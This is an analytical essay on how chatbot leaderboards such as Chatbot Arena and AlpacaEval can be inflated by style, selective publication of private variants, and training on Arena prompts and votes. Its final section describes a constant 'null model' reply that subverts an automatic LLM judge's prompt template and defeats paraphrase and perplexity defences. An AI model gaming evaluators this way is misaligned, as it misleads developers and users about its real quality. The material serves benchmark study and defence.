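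To separate the effect of style from that of content, Arena could show some voters an answer as the model wrote it and others a version with the same content but less padding or plainer formatting, then compare the votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomized trials. Eight months later, Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational, with the same warning that a cheerful tone might go along with better answers.

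Liu (2026) used Arena's public data to test how well style predicts votes. Liu built a statistical model that saw only 11 surface features of the answers, such as word count and the number of paragraphs. Given one battle that an AI model had won and one that it had lost, the statistical model scored the win higher 65.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Liu then kept only the battles between AI models with similar overall win rates, to test whether long, well-formatted answers won only because better models wrote them. The figure fell to 58.5%, still above chance, while predictions from the models' overall win rates gave only 53%.

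Liu's evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". The close battles were chosen because the two models had similar overall win rates, so those rates can hardly predict the winner, and style features can easily predict it better. Style features also vary from prompt to prompt, and the longer answer to a given prompt may be the better one even when the two models are equally good on average. Liu also reports that style features account for only about 4% of the variation in votes, and that the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in the close battles.

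The opposite problem is that style control cannot adjust for features it doesn't include. Huang and colleagues describe Arena's version as covering length, headers, lists and bold type. Caoui found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers, full of "might" and "could". A developer could train a model to sound more certain, whether or not the certainty was justified, and the extra votes would stay in its style-controlled score as if they reflected better answers. Arena's version also omits tables, which appeared in 2% of answers in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Caoui found that tables, lists and bold type helped most when people were looking for information or practical advice.

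Waiting time may also affect votes, though nobody seems to know yet whether slowness helps or hurts. The data company Scale AI ran a rival leaderboard inside its own chat application, where users periodically compared their current model with another. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter only 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it had not measured could explain the pattern. Caoui, by contrast, found that among Arena models with similar test scores, voters somewhat disfavored those that reason at length before answering. Caoui attributes this to impatience, although the Arena data contain no waiting times.

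Even the listed features can still raise a model's score after the adjustment. The formula divides the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum, so if the opponent uses no bold type, an answer with forty bold phrases gets about the same deduction as one with ten. The coefficients are also averages over all models and prompts. If one model's long answers please voters more than long answers usually do, the adjustment removes only the usual amount, and the rest stays in its score.

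Style control can therefore remove too much or too little, so a model's quality may be higher or lower than its adjusted score. The adjustment is still useful for checking whether a model's rank depends on the length and formatting of its answers. A fall like Grok-2 mini's, from sixth to eighteenth, is hard to explain without such a dependence, though the regression can't show whether xAI intended it.

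### Whether voters are entitled to their taste

LMSYS published the style-adjusted ranking beside the original instead of replacing it, and wrote that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Someone choosing a chatbot for the general public may want the original ranking, since the chatbot's users, like the voters, will have to read the answers. A company that feeds a model's output into other software has little use for bold headings and would do better with the adjusted ranking.

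Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, treats style as a real part of the product, as a study of the car market would treat comfort. Caoui used the votes to estimate how much users gained from the models released between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater capability accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and better tone, readability and formatting accounted for the rest. Capability's share was 71% for coding and just over half for practical advice.

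These figures assume that people are better off with the answer they vote for. That is reasonable when both answers are correct and one is easier to read. It is wrong when a voter picks a false answer because it is long and sounds confident, yet Caoui's method would count this as a benefit to the user. The estimate includes both kinds of vote, and there is no way to tell them apart from the votes alone.

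Surge AI thinks the bad votes dominate. It checked 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and called the data "52% Wrong" in a heading. It believes that visitors skim for two seconds and click on whatever looks impressive, and that no statistical correction can turn such votes into a sound evaluation.

The 52% disagreement is hard to interpret because Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes, who rechecked them or how it treated ties. If every vote and every recheck named a winner, the voters did slightly worse than chance. That is difficult to believe, since the experts in Chiang and colleagues' study agreed with Arena's voters 73% to 83% of the time. If the checkers could also answer "tie" or "both are bad", random choices among the four options would produce 75% disagreement, and 52% would mean that the voters did considerably better than chance. Surge AI also has a commercial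 interest in the result, because developers who stop trusting free votes are likely customers for its paid human ratings.

Other evidence gives some support to the charge that voters skim. Huang and colleagues discarded votes from people who had not had time to read both answers, along with other votes they judged to be noise. This removed 394 of the 1,685 votes (23%) in their first round and 9% in the second. But they also inserted battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks in the first round. Many people were evidently reading closely enough to notice an irrelevant answer, though that is much easier than noticing a wrong date.

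Surge AI is also right that style control can't repair a vote for a false answer. If the true and false answers are equally long and equally well formatted, all four style terms are zero and the vote counts in full. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made automatic judges significantly better at taking factual errors into account, but did not significantly improve the judgments of the human raters recruited online.

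## Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer can tune a model for Arena without knowing which traits win votes. It can train several variants, let Arena's visitors vote on all of them, and release the one with the highest score. Some of the gain in score is luck, because one variant will happen to get more than its share of favourable votes. The rest comes from real differences in how much voters like the variants. Arena and its critics have published very different estimates of the total gain, mainly because they disagree about whether a gain from real differences distorts the ranking.

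### How private testing works

Developers often have several candidates for release. A team can repeat the last stage of training with different example answers, rewards or settings, and each variant may do best on a different set of tests. Choosing one involves a compromise, and a clear lead on Arena can decide which one the team releases.

To get Arena scores, the developer connects the variants to the site under code names. Visitors vote on them in ordinary battles and afterwards see only a name such as "goose" or "phantom". Arena calculates the scores in the usual way but shows them only to the developer. The developer then releases one variant, and Arena publishes its score. The others are removed from the site, and their scores aren't published.

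Arena used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, according to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025). The votes a developer used to pick a variant therefore also counted towards its first public score, including any votes it had won by chance.

In its first reply to the criticism, Arena said it published only the score of the model a developer released, so that developers could not report their highest test score. Willison (2025) was disappointed by this answer in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Developers see the scores before deciding what to release, so they can still get their highest score published by releasing the variant that earned it. Arena had also broken this rule that month by listing an experimental Maverick that Meta did not release.

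### Twenty-seven models from Meta

Most of what outsiders know about the scale of private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit by Singh, Nan and colleagues. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles from the site, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models to say who had trained them.

| Developer | Unreleased models on the main leaderboard | Others found only on the image leaderboard |
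|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |

They found none from university laboratories. Another 14 models did not reveal their makers, so some of the counts may be too low.

Many of the audit's authors work for Cohere, which develops language models and competes on Arena. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of a complaint. In November 2024 they asked Arena why its visitors were seeing Cohere's Aya Expanse less often than rival models, and during the discussions they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. Cohere's four variants on the main leaderboard were part of the audit's own experiments. The company stood to gain if readers concluded that its rivals' scores were inflated, which is a reason to check the audit's interpretations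 carefully. The count of Meta's models is more reliable, because it is based on the models' recorded replies and LMArena did not challenge it when listing what it considered the audit's errors.

The two sides disagree about who was allowed to test. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that benefited a handful of companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Both accounts could be largely true if the rules allowed dozens of variants but few developers realised it. LMArena promised to spell out that permission in its next policy, so the old wording was probably unclear.

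The audit does not establish whether Meta published its highest score, because Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores. Some of the 27 variants may also have been candidates for Scout or another model rather than Maverick. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, no longer names Meta. It describes "one provider" that tested 27 variants before making one model public in second place. If that provider is Meta, "public" is inaccurate, because Meta published only the model's score.

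Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began well before 2025. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead a day later. Developing a leading model takes longer than a week, so Google was probably testing more than one at the same time, though the dates don't show how many variants it tried.

### How much luck is worth

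Suppose a developer submits several copies of exactly the same model, and each copy gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each should win half its votes, but chance will typically push the actual share up or down by about 0.9 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point is worth about seven Arena points. A copy's score will therefore typically miss its true value by about 6.3 points. For n votes per copy, the general formula is:

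spread of scores due to luck ≈ 347 / √n

A developer who submits one copy of a model is as likely to lose from luck as to gain, but one who submits several and publishes the highest score will usually gain. The average gain grows with the number of copies. If the scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the higher of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of 50 is 2.25 standard deviations above it.

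| Number of variants | Best score, in standard deviations above average | Gain if the spread is 6.3 points | Gain if the spread is 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 42 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12 | 50 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 54 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 61 |

The 6.3-point column is for identical copies, whose scores differ only by luck. The 27-point column is for variants that also differ in how much voters like them. In both columns, most of the gain comes from the first ten or so variants.

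### Two tests with Cohere's own models

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site in March 2025 with Aya Vision, a family of Cohere models that can also interpret images. They submitted two identical copies of the 8-billion-parameter model without telling Arena that the copies were the same. They also submitted two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. Both had been serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

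| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, identical copies | 1,052 (±21/22) | 1,069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Aya Vision 32B, different versions | 1,059 (±18/23) | 1,097 (±29/25) | 9 |

LMArena, which gives the identical copies' scores as 1,054 and 1,069, objected that their margins of error overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. It is right about the noise, because if these are the usual 95% margins, two copies of one model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result still supports the audit's argument, because a developer who can choose between the two scores will publish the higher one. With margins this wide, always doing this would raise the published score by about six points on average. The margins are much wider than 3,000 votes would give, so the copies had probably received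 far fewer.

The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance, because two equally strong models would differ by this much only about 3% of the time. The larger models' margins also overlap slightly, but margins can overlap even when a difference is unlikely to be luck. The gap may still be exaggerated, since Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extreme ends of what the two models obtained.

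If the gap is real, the higher-scoring version would win about 55% of votes against the other. A developer with conflicting benchmark results for the two versions could easily use that difference to decide which one to release.

### Eleven points or fifty

Arena estimates that private testing yields a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note in reply to the audit, explains that the estimate comes from simulating identical submissions, starting from real Arena votes.

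The table above gives 14 points for the same case, but it counts every vote as a win or a loss. About a quarter of Arena's votes are ties or "both are bad". If each of these counts as half a win, the spread of scores falls to about 5.4 points and the expected gain to 12. The best of 50 identical variants is expected to score 2.25 standard deviations above their average, so Arena's 11 points implies a spread of 4.9. Singh and colleagues' preprint gives a gain of 17.7 points because it uses a rough formula, √(2 ln N) for N variants, which gives 2.80 standard deviations instead of 2.25. The exact multiplier would give 14 points. Arena and Singh and colleagues therefore roughly agree on how many points luck adds.

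They also agree that the boost from luck shrinks as votes accumulate. Suppose a variant goes public with 11 lucky points from its first 3,000 votes. Later votes played no part in the developer's choice, so they are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. By 6,000 total votes, about half of the 11 points will be left, and by 30,000, about one point. Arena calls the effect minimal. But developers advertise their scores at launch, when luck inflates them most, and in November 2026 only seven points separated first place from second.

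The audit's much larger figure comes from a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which the variants really differ. The variants' scores averaged 1,200, and the developer published the best one. With 20 variants, the best scored about 50 points above the average. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points (50 / 1.87).

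Singh and colleagues have reported this figure inconsistently. The revised preprint gives 50 points from 20 variants in both the main text and the appendix, but a summary at the start of the same section gives about 100 points from 10, which would require a spread of 65 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* criticizes a third combination, 100 points from 20 variants. The NeurIPS abstract and conference slides give no figure in points, although the slides keep the Aya experiment and a simulation of two competing developers. The 50-point figure is the one to use, since it appears in both the main text and the appendix.

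Arena correctly objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread assumed in the audit. Measuring the spread among real variants would require the private scores, which the audit did not have, and the one pair of Aya models is too little to estimate it from. But Arena's own simulation assumes that the variants do not differ at all, and a developer looking for its best model has no reason to submit 50 copies of the same one.

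The two estimates measure mostly different things. A total spread of 27 points, of which luck contributes 6.3, leaves about 26 for real differences, because standard deviations combine as squares:

√(26² + 6.3²) ≈ 27

Luck accounts for 6.3² / 27², or about 5%, of the gain. If each variant in the audit's simulation had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck that later votes could remove. The other 47 would remain however many more votes Arena collected, because voters really would like the chosen variant that much more than the average one.

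### When the better-liked variant is not a better model

Arena sees nothing wrong with those 47 points. In its note, it calls helping to select the best model "part of a benchmark's job", and LMArena argued that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". This is a good defence if one variant makes fewer mistakes than the others, because the developer then releases the more accurate model, users benefit, and the score correctly describes what they get.

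The defence fails when voters prefer a variant for its style alone. If the developer releases the more enthusiastic of two equally knowledgeable variants, the published score is higher even though the model's knowledge and reasoning haven't improved. Fresh votes won't correct the score, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones. Style control won't correct it either, because it doesn't adjust for enthusiasm.

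Some evidence suggests that Meta's variants differed in this way. When Singh and colleagues asked the anonymous models for their name and maker, the variant called kronus replied "Llama, trained by Meta." Spider's reply opened with "A refreshingly direct question!" and promised "No fluff", but then added a long paragraph about what its name stands for and how many people had worked on it. The experimental Maverick similarly gave long answers that began by praising the user. Singh and colleagues do not establish that Meta published spider's score, and a few replies about a model's own identity are a small sample. But if Meta's other variants were more like kronus, Arena's voters were choosing between very different personalities.

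Selection alone probably can't explain why the experimental Maverick scored 144 points more than the released one. With a spread of 27 points, the best of 27 variants would be only about 54 points above the average. Either Meta's variants differed far more than the audit's simulation assumed, or the released model was well below their average. If the team tuned one version for Arena and not the other, as Zuckerberg said, that would produce a gap this large without luck.

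Private testing also affects comparisons between developers. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, company A's variants are weaker on average than company B's, but A can still finish ahead by testing several and publishing the best while B submits only one. If A releases its winner, the ranking still correctly shows which of the two published models voters prefer, so a buyer who shares the voters' tastes can rely on it. But it doesn't show an investor that A is better at building models, because B might have led if it had tested as many variants.

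Willison proposed a footnote for the top model on the leaderboard, giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. If all 20 variants scored within ten points of the winner, the developer had built a strong family of models. If the winner was 60 points ahead of the rest, readers would want to know what was different about it. Arena already has these scores, and publishing them would also show the actual spread among variants, which Arena and the audit each had to assume.

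### How many hidden tests a lead can survive

Without such disclosure, readers can still estimate how much hidden testing would make a published lead unconvincing. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, give a method for tests with a fixed set of questions. They use the lead and its margin of error to calculate the largest number of hidden variants for which the lead would still be statistically significant.

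Testing more variants raises a developer's chance of a lucky score less when the variants are similar. Two near-identical models will get nearly the same questions right on a fixed test, so testing both adds hardly any chance. Under Yang and Chen's assumptions, testing 27 related variants is equivalent to testing between 5 and 19 independent ones.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six fixed tests. The top model's lead was statistically significant if its developer had tested only the version it submitted. The lead would have stayed significant with up to 13 hidden variants if those were moderately alike, or 17 if they were somewhat more alike, but not with 27. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were too small to be significant even with no hidden testing.

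The reduction from 27 attempts to between 5 and 19 does not directly apply to luck on Arena, where each variant gets its own prompts and voters. Even identical copies can receive different scores there, as the two Aya models did. Near-copies therefore still give a developer extra chances of a lucky score on Arena, although they are almost useless for gaming a fixed test. The developer would gain more by testing variants that really differ.

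Yang and Chen's method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. A developer on Arena can test a few variants, see which one voters like, and train the next few to resemble it. Meta had time to do this. In Singh and colleagues' sample, the variant called frost appeared most often on 17 February 2025, while gaia, rhea and falcon peaked on 19 March, a week before the apparent date in the experimental Maverick's name. The audit does not establish that Meta used the early scores to train the later variants. If Meta did, the gain could be much larger than any of these calculations suggest, because each new set of variants would be closer to what voters like.

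## Training on a leaderboard's own prompts and votes

A developer with models on Arena also receives prompts that visitors type, and can train on them. Arena also shares some votes, and since December 2025 NVIDIA has stated in its technical reports that it trains reward models on these votes. It is harder to tell whether such data make a model better or only better suited to Arena. In the best-known experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a small model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts but barely changed its score on a knowledge test.

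### How developers get the data

Most prompts reach developers through their own servers. When a battle includes a model that its developer hosts, Arena sends the visitor's prompt to the developer's server. The developer can keep every prompt it receives this way, though it doesn't learn which model won. If another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a share of its data.

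Developers have to get the votes from Arena. In its policy, LMSYS (2024) offered developers up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models, and early access to data to improve their models. It promised to publish the same data later. It said it released only 20% of its data in order to limit overfitting and the leaking of test prompts, so LMSYS took that risk seriously a year before the audit raised it.

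Cohere logged 567,319 requests from Arena's site on its own servers. Arena shared only 43,729 battles with Cohere, covering about a year.

The terms later became looser. The mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* dropped the promise to publish whatever a developer had received, although it committed the company to publishing every vote behind the leaderboard from July 2025. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers get conversations from tests of their unreleased models "to help them improve their models", and the 20% limit is gone. The company also sells evaluations with samples of user feedback, according to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*.

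Outsiders can use the public datasets. LMArena released 140,000 conversations in July 2025, each with both answers and the vote. About 26% of the newer prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics.

### Who receives the most

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from how many battles its models had fought.

| Developer or group | Estimated share of Arena data |
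|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models, combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models, combined | 8.9% |

Each vote compares two answers, so Arena's roughly three million votes cover about six million answers. OpenAI's models would have written about 1.2 million of them.

LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the data, and that the audit's much lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma. That lower figure covers only models with the most permissive licences. The two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on open models' share of battles.

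The shares measure how often models appeared, not how much data their developers received. The developer of an open-weight model hosted elsewhere may have received very little. The estimates also rely on public leaderboard statistics, which omit the private variants that gave developers additional prompts. Both problems probably understate the largest companies' advantage.

### What developers say they do with it

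A developer can use Arena data in three main ways. It can train a model to imitate good answers to the prompts, or train a reward model on the votes. It can also leave the conversations out of training and use them as a guide, for instance by adding more Russian or coding examples if Arena's visitors ask for them. Singh and colleagues think developers are probably exploiting the data, but the audit has no direct evidence of what any rival did with it.

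For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA trained a large Qwen model from Alibaba to judge answers. It used HelpSteer3 (another set of preference judgments), a "commercially-friendly subset" of Arena's 140,000 conversations and some synthetic safety examples, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The reward model reasons about the strengths of two answers, grades each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and rates which is better.

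NVIDIA then had its chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt in the same collection. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments per prompt, so the reward model compared each answer only with the next one in a ring, which took 16. The Arena data therefore supplied both votes to train the reward model and prompts to train the chatbot.

During this training the chatbot's responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning it writes before answering. NVIDIA then gave extra reward to shorter reasoning and shorter answers, with a bonus for the shortest among those with top grades. Total length fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. A company interested only in Arena votes would have had little reason to shorten the answers, since longer answers win more votes.

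NVIDIA also reported an average of 67.7% on the second version of Arena-Hard, against 57.8% for a Qwen model of similar size. NVIDIA had trained its model on prompts from Arena's visitors. Other parts of the training may have contributed more to its lead, and the published results don't separate the effects.

Later NVIDIA models used the same data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the whole collection and the rewards for brevity. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA added newer human judgments and applied the reward model throughout reinforcement learning and in a separate final stage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions "newly collected preference data" in describing this training but does not give its source.

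Google has disclosed less. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives an Arena score of 1,451 for the largest Gemma 4 model, which placed it 43rd in June 2026. In the section on chat training, Google describes what it filtered out of the data, such as personal information and duplicates, but doesn't say whether any of the data came from Arena. Google identifies almost no sources in that section, so the omission is not evidence that it used Arena data.

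More disclosure is possible. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, lists its prompt sources and how many prompts came from each, including 302,406 from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The institute also found that preference data often encourage wordy answers, and adjusted its own data to counter this.

### How often prompts repeat

Singh and colleagues tested the claim that Arena's prompts are hard to train for because visitors keep writing new ones. They looked for repeats in 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut each month's prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Counting prompts that a language model rated as nearly identical in meaning raises the figure to 9%.

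Some of the repetition within a month may come from battles between two Cohere models, which would send the company the same prompt twice. In March, Cohere was also running three private variants at once. Such battles can't explain prompts that returned a month later.

Memorizing prompts would, by itself, raise a model's score only modestly. Suppose a model has already seen 7% of next month's prompts, and this raises its win rate on them from 50% to 70%. Its overall win rate then rises by 1.4 percentage points, which adds about ten Arena points to its score. That would matter near the top of the leaderboard, but it is far less than the 144 points between the two versions of Maverick.

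Knowing what visitors ask about could help more. In one release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. What visitors ask also changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1% to nearly 16% by December 2024. A developer with a steady supply of current prompts can follow such changes, while one that depends on occasional public releases will be months behind.

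### A small model trained on three mixes

To estimate how useful Arena data are for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' respective training examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples each, or about 166,000 examples in all.

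They then compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o judging the answers. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a knowledge test.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain of "up to 112%" in the audit's abstract is the relative increase in the model's win rate against Llama, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which made the two models roughly even. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came with the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues did not tune the mixes or the training settings, so a developer that did might gain more.

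LMArena replied that the experiment isn't reliable evidence about Arena itself, because Arena-Hard has fixed prompts, an automatic judge and no human votes. This is a fair objection to reading 112% as a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing many different models, so it doesn't establish that a change in one model's training will move both scores equally. If Arena data taught the model habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do, its Arena score would rise less than its Arena-Hard score.

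Still, a 26-percentage-point increase on a test built to track Arena is a good reason to expect some gain on Arena itself, though its size is unknown.

### Style, familiar topics or skill

Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to Arena and may be overfitting. The scores are weak evidence, because MMLU mostly tests facts that a model learns before chat training, so even good chat training may not raise them. For instance, the small LLaMA model that Zheng and colleagues trained on conversations improved greatly on MT-Bench but hardly at all on MMLU. It is also unclear whether Arena data caused the fall in MMLU, because the copy with the most Arena data scored higher than the one with 30%, and each mix had only one training run.

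The experiment also changed several things at once. More Arena data meant less of Cohere's own data, so the model may have improved just because it saw more ordinary conversations. Singh and colleagues describe the Arena portion as "samples from Arena battles". If these samples included answers from much stronger models, the small model could have improved by imitating them, regardless of the prompts.

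Three training sets of equal size would help separate these explanations. The first would pair Arena prompts with a strong model's answers. The second would use the same prompts, with the content of those answers rewritten in a short, plain style. The third would pair WildChat prompts with answers from the same strong model. People would then vote on the three chatbots, using new prompts from Arena and elsewhere, and experts would check the answers for errors.

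If the chatbot trained on plain answers lost votes without making more mistakes, style would explain much of the gain. If the one trained on WildChat did worse on Arena prompts but equally well on others, familiarity with Arena's topics would explain some of it. A chatbot that had become more skilled should make fewer errors on both Arena prompts and others.

Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, distinguishes training on Arena's own questions from training on the kind of task its visitors set, which can be a legitimate way to improve a model. The paper proposes that Arena release all its data so that every developer can prepare equally. This would make the contest fairer, but if voters reward confident mistakes, every developer's model could learn to make them from the data.

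When one open-weight model leads another, researchers can apply the same reasoning by training both on the same Arena data. If the lead disappears, it probably came from the leading model's earlier exposure to such data.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, AI agents retrained their chatbots after each agent received a few hundred human votes. The ten chatbots' median gain relative to the reference model was 28 points after adjustment for style, enough to turn an even match into a 54% win rate. One chatbot, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, with its score for doing so on the StrongREJECT test rising from 2.6 to 24.5. But every agent received extra training time along with the votes, and none received extra time alone, so the experiment can't show how much of either change came from the votes.

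## How models win over automatic judges

Telling a model to write more can raise its score with an automatic judge. Dubois and colleagues used AlpacaEval to compare GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers, with GPT-4 Turbo also acting as the judge. Its win rate was 50% with no added instruction, 64.3% when they told it to answer with as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information.

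They gave the same two requests to other models and corrected every win rate for length. Each arrow in the table points from the uncorrected win rate to the corrected one.

| Model | Told to be concise | No added request | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
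| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Before the correction, Claude 2.1 trailed Mixtral when both answered normally, but one sentence asking Claude for detail would have put it six points ahead. The correction shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10. Claude 2.1 still gains five points from being verbose, and every model except Mixtral still loses several from being brief. Some of that loss may be fair, since a model that tries to be very brief can leave out something the user needed.

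### Setting the length difference to zero

The correction starts from the probabilities that the judge gives as its verdicts on AlpacaEval's instructions. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to them:

P(model preferred) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

Here logistic(x) means 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In it, γ is the instruction's difficulty, estimated from all the models on the leaderboard, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects this model. The tanh function flattens out, so extreme padding has little more effect than moderate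 padding. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's counts as 0.76, and one three standard deviations longer counts as 0.995.

After fitting the regression, they set d to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results. Suppose a model has θ = −0.5 and φ = 0.8, and its answers to two instructions are each one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, for both instructions. Suppose also that the difficulty term is +0.6 for the first instruction and −0.6 for the second.

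| Instruction | With the actual lengths | With equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| First | logistic(0.71) = 67.0% | logistic(0.10) = 52.5% |
| Second | logistic(−0.49) = 38.0% | logistic(−1.10) = 25.0% |
| Average | 52.5% | 38.7% |

The model seemed slightly better than the baseline, but the regression attributes that lead to length and puts it well behind.

Arena's style control uses the same coefficients for every model, whereas AlpacaEval fits φ separately for each one. A new AlpacaEval entry therefore doesn't change any other model's score, but a developer could exploit the separate fit by cutting the model's answers to a few characters wherever it was likely to lose anyway. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict wins at normal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, and a simple version of the correction raised the win rate from an uncorrected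 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate, and they found no noticeable effect on honest entries. Another proposed method, which averages a model's win rates on its longer and its shorter answers, was much easier to exploit, with truncation raising the score by 40.8 points.

The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But there was still an incentive to look for the best length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey stated length limits. When only the limit changed, the model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model.

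### One reply to every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a judge's score can differ from the usefulness of a reply. They built a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction, and it scored near or above the best real models on all three benchmarks they used.

| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best real model before October 2024 |
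|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% (verified), 78.5% (community) |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first questions only | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's maintainers have checked the verified results but not the community ones. A person would not choose the constant reply over a real answer to any of the questions.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues first tried replies that praised their own accuracy and clarity, but the judge gave these win rates below 1%. The reply that succeeded interfered with how the judge read the template containing the question and answers, so the judge no longer compared the real answers. They improved this reply with an automated search on a separate, public set of instructions. Because they never used the benchmarks' own questions, keeping those questions secret would not have stopped them.

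The length correction made the result worse. The constant reply's win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9% before the correction, which raised it by almost ten points because the reply was short. The regression treats both responses as attempts to answer the question and cannot detect when one is not.

Two other defences failed. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested whether publishing only paraphrases of the judge's instructions would protect a benchmark. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, a reply developed on the paraphrases still achieved a 92.1% win rate with the original instructions. They also tried a filter for improbable text, set loosely enough to accept all of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. It accepted an earlier version of the reply that had achieved a 76.8% win rate.

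This was cheating rather than tuning for taste, because the reply's style did not earn the score. If a company released such a model, the first user would discover the trick. But the trick also worked when Zheng, Pang and colleagues attached it to ordinary answers from GPT-3.5, and a reader skimming a results file might accept those answers. A high score from an automatic judge is therefore weak evidence of quality until somebody has read a sample of the answers.

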